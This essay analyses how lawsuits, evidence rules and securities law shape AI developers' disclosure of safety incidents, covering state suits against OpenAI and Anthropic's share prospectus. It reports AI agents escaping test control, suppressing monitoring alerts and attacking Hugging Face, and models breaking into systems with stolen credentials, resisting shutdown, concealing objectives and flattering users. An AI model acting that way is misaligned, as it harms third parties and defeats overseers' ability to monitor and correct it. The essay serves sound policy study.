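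Florida filed the first state suit on June 1, 2026, against five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children. The announcement does not identify any of those warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit makes ten claims and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages, and the company's profits from the conduct.

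If the warnings exist, Florida may be able to get them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath. Discovery raises q, the chance of exposure, without anyone having to leak. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes OpenAI executives' early thoughts about profit and cites press coverage of a diary kept by Greg Brockman, the company's president, which became public during the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. The entries are not about dangerous models, but they show how a private document made public in one case can be used in another.

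Other states are also investigating OpenAI. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) describes a June subpoena for documents on subjects including minors, health data and model sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree). *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (MLex, 2026) reports that 15 attorneys general told the company in August to keep everything related to the Hugging Face attack. A company that deletes records after such a letter risks sanctions for destroying evidence, on top of the original claim.

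But evidence produced in discovery often never becomes public. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the death of her son, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward. The companies agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, before any trial could put the evidence in open court. A developer with damaging internal records has a strong reason to settle, and the families who would otherwise expose those records have good reasons to accept.

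Some plaintiffs want the duty to warn to extend to people who never used the product. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman had used ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, for allegedly failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's argument is harder to make there because the company had flagged the alleged shooter's account in 2025 without telling the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). If courts impose a duty only on companies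 that actually knew of a danger, a developer that monitors its users takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't, so the duty also needs to cover companies that should have known.

### Acknowledging in public, denying in court

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The Raines alleged this kind of failure. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

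The same pattern appears elsewhere. A user's suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), quotes OpenAI's admission that its GPT-4o model had skewed towards overly supportive answers. OpenAI told Engadget that ChatGPT was not responsible for the Florida shooting, and said in the same statement that it was continually strengthening its safeguards.

These positions are consistent, since a safeguard can be unreliable in general without having caused a particular death. Defendants also deny allegations almost automatically, because California courts treat any important allegation left unanswered as true. OpenAI's answer to the Raines is therefore poor evidence of what its staff believe about the case.

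The lawsuits are evidence of which disclosures to expect. If OpenAI says that long conversations generally weaken its safeguards, that helps a plaintiff somewhat but doesn't settle what caused the harm in a particular case. Saying that the safeguards failed in one identified conversation would come close to conceding the case. A company with competent lawyers will readily make the general statement and avoid the specific one, although outsiders need details of individual cases to work out how a safeguard fails and how often.

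Judges have so far done little to test the denials. On April 13, 2026, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its suit alongside a separate state case over his mother's death. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge ruled on whether the two cases overlapped too much, not on ChatGPT's role. Florida also won a procedural point when Judge Aileen Cannon sent its case back to state court after OpenAI had moved it to federal court, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

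### California's suit of November 16, 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. About six weeks after serving it, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

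His first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it deliberately removed safeguards from those models and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This concealment claim depends on what OpenAI said as well as what it left out. A developer that had promised nothing about its testing would be harder to sue on this ground.

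The second claim is public nuisance, conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim can also depend on what the defendant knew. When California cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint for public nuisance, an appeals court held in 2017 that the companies were liable only if they had promoted the paint while actually knowing of the hazard. OpenAI's past warnings about dangerous AI could help the state meet a similar test.

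Bonta relies heavily on that record. He points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports his claim that the attack was foreseeable. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cites OpenAI's October report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report the company published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Of OpenAI's disclosures, the October report was the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the company speaks only when exposure is likely, and the state was using it as evidence against OpenAI within weeks.

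The most quoted number in the case also came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Bonta's public statement called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents" and that his office elsewhere called them cyber incidents. International Business Times UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had published at least 20 incidents by October 20, so the private figure was about four times the public one, although the two may count different things.

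The public learned the number because a regulator put it in a lawsuit. This casts doubt on the idea that developers will be more candid in private, because a private disclosure lowers D only while it stays private. Other developers now know that a figure they give to the attorney general can appear in a complaint a few weeks later. The public did benefit, since it learned of incidents that OpenAI's voluntary reports had not covered.

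Bonta still accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Myrow that the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since briefings don't give investigators the documents they need to check what they are told.

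One factual dispute could affect how a court judges OpenAI's candour. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But in its technical report, OpenAI says that it found the connection itself and then told Hugging Face. Internal messages from July 16 to 20 should settle the matter if the case reaches discovery. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened and a court order to improve monitoring and safeguards.

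The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up related profits and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could instead count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. Under that method, the penalty depends on how widely a company spread false reassurance, so the cheapest way to limit it is to make fewer claims about safety, including true ones.

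Pusateri's main public reply was that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major developers have found in their own models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes him saying the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour since July. The complaint about unequal treatment has some basis, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have admitted break-ins by their own models and Bonta's suit names none of them. But the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents, and Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI did, so OpenAI would probably have drawn the first suit even if it had published nothing else. Its later reports added detail, which a rival has reason to consider when deciding how much to publish about its own incidents.

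### When a warning becomes an admission

Florida had used OpenAI's words even more directly. On September 28 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. According to Tom's Hardware, his motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It also quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who wanted broader interventions, and Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that the company should not train models unless it could make an extremely strong case that humans would keep control of them.

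According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), Uthmeier wrote that the defendants had asked the government to "tie them to the mast" and that he was answering their cry for help. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would apply outside Florida even if the state wins.

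On November 12, four nonprofits used the same method in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco. The Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits rely on executives' past remarks, including Altman's 2015 comment that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. The nonprofits want to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

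In *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, Athrappully (2026) reports that the suit also cites a document Anthropic had filed with the securities regulator two days earlier. Companies write such filings partly to protect themselves from their own shareholders, so a warning that reduces one kind of liability can add to another. Athrappully also mentions a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Developers can still dispute what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it.

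The nonprofits face obstacles that Bonta does not. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law cannot collect civil penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property. Fear of a future catastrophe does not count as such a loss. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry based on interviews. General warnings show that an industry expected trouble, but they do not identify a fault in any particular system.

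Because of this difference, the suits are likely to discourage specific disclosures more than broad warnings. Executives have made broad predictions of disaster for a decade and cannot take them back, so another one adds little to D. An incident report can give a plaintiff the date, the failed safeguard and the ignored alarm, which would otherwise have to be found through discovery. Such specific evidence is also what other developers and regulators can best use.

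### What a court may hear

American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. The rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, does not protect a defendant from its own blog posts, system cards or incident reports. However, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops a plaintiff from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep companies from putting off repairs for fear that the repairs would be used as evidence of fault.

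The exception usually covers the repair but not the investigation. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of stress tests that the manufacturer had run after a crash, because a test is not a remedy. In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the exception could prevent plaintiffs from using OpenAI's new, more isolated test environments as proof of negligence. It would probably not keep out the passage in OpenAI's technical report about the alarm on June 27 and the staff who advised that testing could continue. That passage explains why the repair was necessary and is the most useful part of the report for anyone trying to prevent another attack.

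The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury in the suit. If OpenAI fixes a fault in May and agents attack someone in July, the victim can use the May repair to show what the company already knew. Courts may still admit repairs made after the injury for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it.

California's version of the rule protects companies even less. It covers negligence and culpable conduct, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it does not apply to strict liability for defective products. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Under *Ault*, the family could try to use those controls to support their strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence.

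A company can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and material they prepare for expected litigation. The underlying facts are never privileged, but an analysis of them may be, so a developer has a reason to have its lawyers run any investigation.

### Does liability bring evidence out?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made the fullest case for using liability to reduce AI dangers in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers collect the profits of a risky system while other people bear much of the risk. He argues that making developers pay for the harm would give them a reason to reduce it, which they know how to do better than a regulator does. He thinks ordinary negligence law does this badly because a plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and there may be no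 known precaution against misalignment. He therefore favours strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful.

Courts can't compensate victims of the largest harms if the company is bankrupt or the plaintiffs are dead. Weil would therefore have courts also charge for those risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller accidents of the same kind. Suppose each release of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion in harm and a 1% chance of causing a small related accident. The expected catastrophic loss is $1 million per release. Because only one release in 100 leads to an accident, a court would have to add $100 million to the damages in each accident to recover that loss.

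Weil aims to prevent harm, and his proposals have mixed effects on disclosure. The extra $100 million raises D for any company that reports such an accident. In the earlier example, D rises from $200 million to $300 million. With S at $300 million, disclosure then saves the company money only if the chance of exposure is above 50%, up from 40%. Courts would have to raise the penalty for concealment to $450 million to bring the threshold back to 40%.

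Strict liability favours disclosure. In a negligence case, a test result showing that the developer knew of a danger can decide the outcome, which gives developers a reason not to publish such results, or not to run the tests at all. Under strict liability, the developer owes compensation whether or not it knew, so it gains less by avoiding tests or hiding results, although its knowledge still matters for punitive damages. Developers may not face this rule soon. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that current law makes strict liability unlikely if courts see AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

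Computer security also provides the best evidence for the opposite worry, that liability suppresses early warnings. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with people who deal with data breaches. They found that companies often put lawyers in charge after a breach, and that the lawyers, afraid of creating evidence for plaintiffs, sometimes told the technical investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements. This left the companies and their insurers with less to learn from. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but lawyers handling an AI incident would have much the same reason to discourage written findings.

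OpenAI's behaviour in the autumn of 2026 is some evidence against the worry that legal pressure will stop developers from disclosing incidents. By early October it had received the preservation letter from 15 states, Florida's motion quoting its disclosures, and California's subpoena. It still published four more incidents in the middle of the month and disclosed the disabled monitoring alerts on October 20. But it had recently promised in its framework to report regularly, and breaking that promise during an investigation would have looked terrible. California's suit is a stronger test, because OpenAI now knows that a state will use such reports in court.

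### Safe harbours and their critics

A safe harbour reduces legal penalties for a company that meets stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. American aviation has two well-known versions. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. Federal law also bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. They can still use the investigators' factual findings, so the protection mainly covers the Board's analysis and its conclusion about the cause.

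The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is the AI bill that comes closest to trading legal protection for disclosure. It would shield developers from some civil suits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. In return, a developer would have to publish the model's design specifications and a model card (a summary of its tests and limits), and update both within 30 days of finding an important new failure. The shield would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively supported the bill but objected that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. Developers with bad findings would be the most likely to choose secrecy.

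As first written, California's SB 813, another 2025 bill, offered a different bargain. Private bodies would certify developers, and certification would give developers a defence against injury suits. Developers could have chosen among competing certifiers, so each certifier would have had a commercial reason to be lenient. Weil's reasoning also supports an objection to any such shield. If developers understand their systems better than whoever writes the standard, a company that meets the standard but knows of a further danger loses its financial reason to act on it.

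*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue outside researchers who test their models in good faith, or suspend those researchers' accounts. This would raise q without taking anything from victims, but it would not help reveal internal incidents that outsiders cannot test for.

A narrower form of protection might avoid some of these problems. A state could bar the use of a prompt incident report as evidence but still let victims sue on other evidence, as aviation law does with accident conclusions. Victims would lose less than under immunity from suit, but the company would also gain less, because victims could use a published report to work out what to request in discovery. Researchers have measured the results of both this kind of protection and a more generous form of candour in American medicine.

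### What happened when hospitals admitted errors

In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began changing how it handled medical errors, and its full programme was running by 2003. Staff investigated, told patients what had gone wrong, apologised, and offered compensation when they concluded that the care had been unreasonable. They defended care they thought was sound. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims from before and after the change, using 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007.

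| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |
| Monthly liability cost, relative to before | 1 | 0.41 | −59% |

These are large improvements, but the study had no control group. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, and Kachalia and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not prove that the programme caused the improvements. Boothman also helped to run the programme he was evaluating. A 2018 study by Kachalia and others compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that did not. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal defence costs, and other outcomes did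 not change significantly. Liability trends did not worsen at any of the hospitals. Together, the studies suggest that candour with an offer of compensation did not raise these hospitals' costs and may have saved them money.

Apology laws are closer to the narrow safe harbour. Most US states have passed such laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy, or in some states an admission of fault, as evidence. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) found that these laws were followed by smaller payments and faster settlements in cases with severe injuries. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used more detailed data, covering malpractice claims against 90% of the doctors in one specialty nationwide. It found that the laws had no substantial effect on claims against doctors who regularly performed surgery, but that other doctors became more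 likely to be sued and the average payment to resolve a claim against them rose.

McMichael and colleagues' explanation depends on what the patient already knows. A surgical error is often obvious, so an apology reveals little. But a patient may not know about a missed diagnosis until the doctor apologises, and can then look for other evidence even though the apology is inadmissible. Hugging Face was like the surgical patient, because it had already found the attack and was investigating. An internal test result or a near miss is more like the missed diagnosis. Keeping the developer's report out of court would not stop it from alerting plaintiffs, and the developer could not follow Michigan's approach of offering compensation along with the admission when nobody has been hurt yet.

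## Anthropic's share prospectus: what investors must be told

If a company sells new shares while hiding something important about itself, and the shares then fall in value, the buyers can sue even if nobody was injured. Securities law can therefore cover near misses and worrying test results that injury law mostly does not. It applied to Anthropic when the company first sold shares to the public, in the autumn of 2026.

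Anthropic announced in June that it had given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, a confidential draft of its registration statement. The company published the statement, also called an S-1, which contains the prospectus that buyers read, on October 26. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2 and set a price range on November 10, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19.

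### What Section 11 punishes

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement misstated a material fact when it took effect. The company is also liable if the statement left out a material fact that the rules required, or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful.

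A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to invest. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) traces this definition to a 1976 Supreme Court case, *TSC Industries v. Northway*. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. Both rulings judge importance from an investor's point of view. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' stock awards. A near miss that had a 1% chance of costing the company $50 billion would have had an expected cost of $500 million, or 0.03% of that value. Investors might reasonably ignore it, even though it would matter to the people it put at risk.

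The damages are a weaker deterrent than they look. If Anthropic had known of a danger that would take $20 off its share price, admitting it before selling 980 million shares would have reduced the proceeds by about $19.6 billion. If it had hidden the danger and the shares had later fallen from $83 to $63, it would have owed buyers about the same amount, because Section 11 lets them recover only what they overpaid. Unless exposure was certain, hiding the danger would therefore have cost less on average.

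Section 11 is more effective because buyers can also sue the directors, the officers who sign the document and the investment banks that sell the shares. These defendants can escape liability if they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the document was accurate. A bank earns much the same fee however long the risk section is, but it can owe up to the full price of the shares it sold. Its lawyers therefore want every known problem disclosed in the document.

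A specific warning also helps the company's defence. A company that reported a fact cannot have omitted it, and courts often excuse an optimistic forecast if the same document explained what could go wrong. Vague warnings do not provide this protection, and a warning can itself be misleading if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In *In re Facebook* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic is based, let investors sue over Facebook's warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data. The investors alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. That was a fraud case, not a Section 11 case, but it gives Anthropic a reason to distinguish in its prospectus between problems that have already occurred and those that might.

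### What Anthropic reported as fact and what it called possible

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the risk section of Anthropic's filing. The equivalent section was 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. Length is a poor measure of candour, since many of Anthropic's pages are about chip supplies, cloud contracts and data centres. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

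The filing's most quoted sentence reports concerns, raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the sentence in full. Elsewhere in the filing, the company is more direct about its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describe several such passages.

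| Subject | Reported as fact | Described as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models entered outside systems without permission (Mills) | The consequences could grow more severe as models gain autonomy (CBS News) |
| Loss of control | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (Nolan) | Anthropic may become less able to measure misalignment. AI systems could do harm at scale without human intervention (Nolan) |
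| Misuse | The most capable models have shown abilities that could help people build chemical or biological weapons (ABC News). A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in attacks on about 30 targets (NDTV Profit) | Misuse in areas such as biology could do even greater harm (Nolan) |
| Self-improving systems | Models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research (Nolan) | Flaws could pass into later models and be hard to detect (CBS News) |

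The middle column contains evidence of danger, and the right-hand column contains predictions. Some sentences combine the two, such as Anthropic's statement that people "have been and may in the future again be" able to get around its safeguards. One would expect this wording after the Facebook case.

Anthropic gives the most detail about the break-ins. In one, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read an individual's personal information. The company disputes the most worrying explanation, saying it found no evidence that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But it also says in the filing that the models have become better at concealing their objectives, which weakens that reassurance. The reassurance also carries some legal risk, because the Supreme Court held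 in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis.

### Did readers learn anything new?

On a favourable reading, the law made Anthropic admit risks that few companies would volunteer. In Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, credits the American listing rules, which he says force a company to set out its risks very clearly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

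Few of these admissions were new in October, which suggests that the law did not force them out. Anthropic had announced the break-ins in July and September. It had published the blackmail results and its account of the Chinese hacking campaign in 2025, and it had already discussed in its system cards how much its models could help people who want to build weapons.

In places the filing was vaguer and milder than what Anthropic and its staff had already said publicly. The company told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code, but in June its paper *When AI Builds Itself* had put the figure at over 80%. The filing's sentence on existential risk gives no probability, but in September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning its models, had said on social media that the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade was more than 10%. According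 to The State of AI, he also said that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The disclosure most likely to be new information is how much revenue Anthropic earned from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that these customers accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. Some outside experts believe that much of it came from distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic had an obvious reason to tell investors about this revenue, because it could lose it by enforcing its own rules. The figure also gives outsiders information about misuse that a test report would not.

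Mowshowitz is therefore right about the tone of the existential-risk passage, but less so about the filing as a whole, which states plainly that the models have broken into real systems and have abilities useful to weapon-makers. The favourable reading fits Anthropic poorly, because the company was already publishing most of this voluntarily. The law mainly made directors and banks liable for claims that had previously appeared in blog posts and system cards.

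Better evidence may arrive from about mid-December 2026, when the SEC could publish its staff's comments on Anthropic's draft prospectus and the company's replies. The agency normally publishes these no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. If the comments show that the staff had to ask for the passages on misalignment, the favourable reading would look much stronger.

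### How investors responded

The warnings did not visibly hurt the sale. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 and sold about 980 million at $83. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion and that the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. The shares lost some of that gain later in the day.

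Investors mostly discussed things other than the risk that AI could end the world. Tomasz Tunguz of Theory Ventures told Fried that the case for the company was its fast growth, high margins and operating profit. The case against it, he said, was its $637 billion of computing commitments, contracts it cannot cancel and no guarantee that customers will stay.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The same is true of every other investment, so a buyer who fears extinction has no financial reason to prefer a different company. In a smaller disaster, investors would bear only the part of the cost that the company has to pay. Anthropic says that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, which would leave more of the cost with the company and, if it runs out of money, with the victims.

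The price may also have been strong because most of the evidence was already public and buyers had taken it into account. If so, we can infer little from it about how they would treat a new and serious finding. Nobody knows what the shares would have fetched with a shorter risk section. Still, other developers can now see that a company can publish 93 pages of warnings and complete the largest share offering on record, which should make them less afraid of writing their own.

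The high opening price also weakens Section 11. Buyers can claim only for losses below the offer price, so the shares would have to fall by more than a quarter from $111.50 before the company owed them anything. Shareholders who want more disclosure also cannot outvote the founders, who together hold 50.1% of the votes.

### The price of speaking, according to Anthropic

Anthropic also warns investors that it expects its public positions on AI safety and regulation to affect how officials treat it, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on a Politico report. The possible consequences it lists include investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its employees. Anthropic says influential politicians and regulators have already criticised it for these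 positions. The warning does not name President Trump.

In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that in August a federal court found the government's actions retaliatory, but that in September an appeals panel upheld the designation, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. This shows that a developer can face serious consequences for taking a position on safety. It is weaker evidence that officials punish companies for publishing test results, because the dispute was about terms of use.

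If companies do face retaliation for speaking about danger at all, it works like the fixed cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model and gives more of them a reason to stay silent. Anthropic names litigation as a second such cost, warning that its own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Less than three weeks later, the four nonprofits' suit cited one of Anthropic's securities filings.

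The offering gave Anthropic a reason to say less outside the prospectus. It declined to answer questions from the Los Angeles Times for *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), citing rules that restrict what a company may say while it is selling shares. It still announced the break-ins in July, after submitting its confidential draft.

In a message after trading began, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems are safe, and said the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. The two positions can be compatible, since a company can delay an unsafe model without slowing the whole field. But Amodei's promise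 goes further than the filing, and Section 11 does not cover it. An investor who sued over it would normally have to prove fraud.

### SpaceX, OpenAI and rules written for AI

SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, sold shares to the public in June under the same law. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News, compared with 93 of 335 for Anthropic. The gap suggests that the law leaves companies a good deal of choice about how much to say. However, SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI is a smaller part of what its investors are buying, and page counts do not show how frankly either company described its models.

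OpenAI will be a more informative case of how Section 11 affects disclosure, because it has voluntarily published less than Anthropic and so has more left to disclose. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two law firms working on OpenAI's offering, but as of November 19 the company was not known to have published a registration statement. Its directors and banks will have to decide whether a reasonable investor would want to know about the incidents it has reported to California's attorney general but not to the public.

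A company faces less pressure to disclose after an offering. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, only over statements that an omission made misleading. Public companies must still file annual and quarterly reports, and a shorter report called an 8-K within four business days of certain events. Strauss and colleagues studied more than 7,800 AI-related 8-Ks and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news.

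They propose that the SEC explain which AI risks and incidents are material, add an AI incident category to the 8-K, require a yearly account of how each company governs AI, and prosecute misleading claims. They would also reverse parts of the 2012 JOBS Act, which made it easier for large companies to stay private. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026, before it had to publish a risk section.

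Strauss and colleagues take as their model a 2023 rule on cyberattacks, which they say has made reports faster and easier to compare. That rule covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so it would not clearly apply when a developer's agents break into someone else's. A category for AI incidents could cover such cases. But the cyber rule's deadline runs from the day the company decides that an incident is material, and Strauss and colleagues want to keep materiality as the test. Their examples of material incidents are systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require widespread fixes for customers, and the loss of an essential outside model. The messages that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki were useful evidence about misalignment but would hardly have changed anyone's decision to buy shares.

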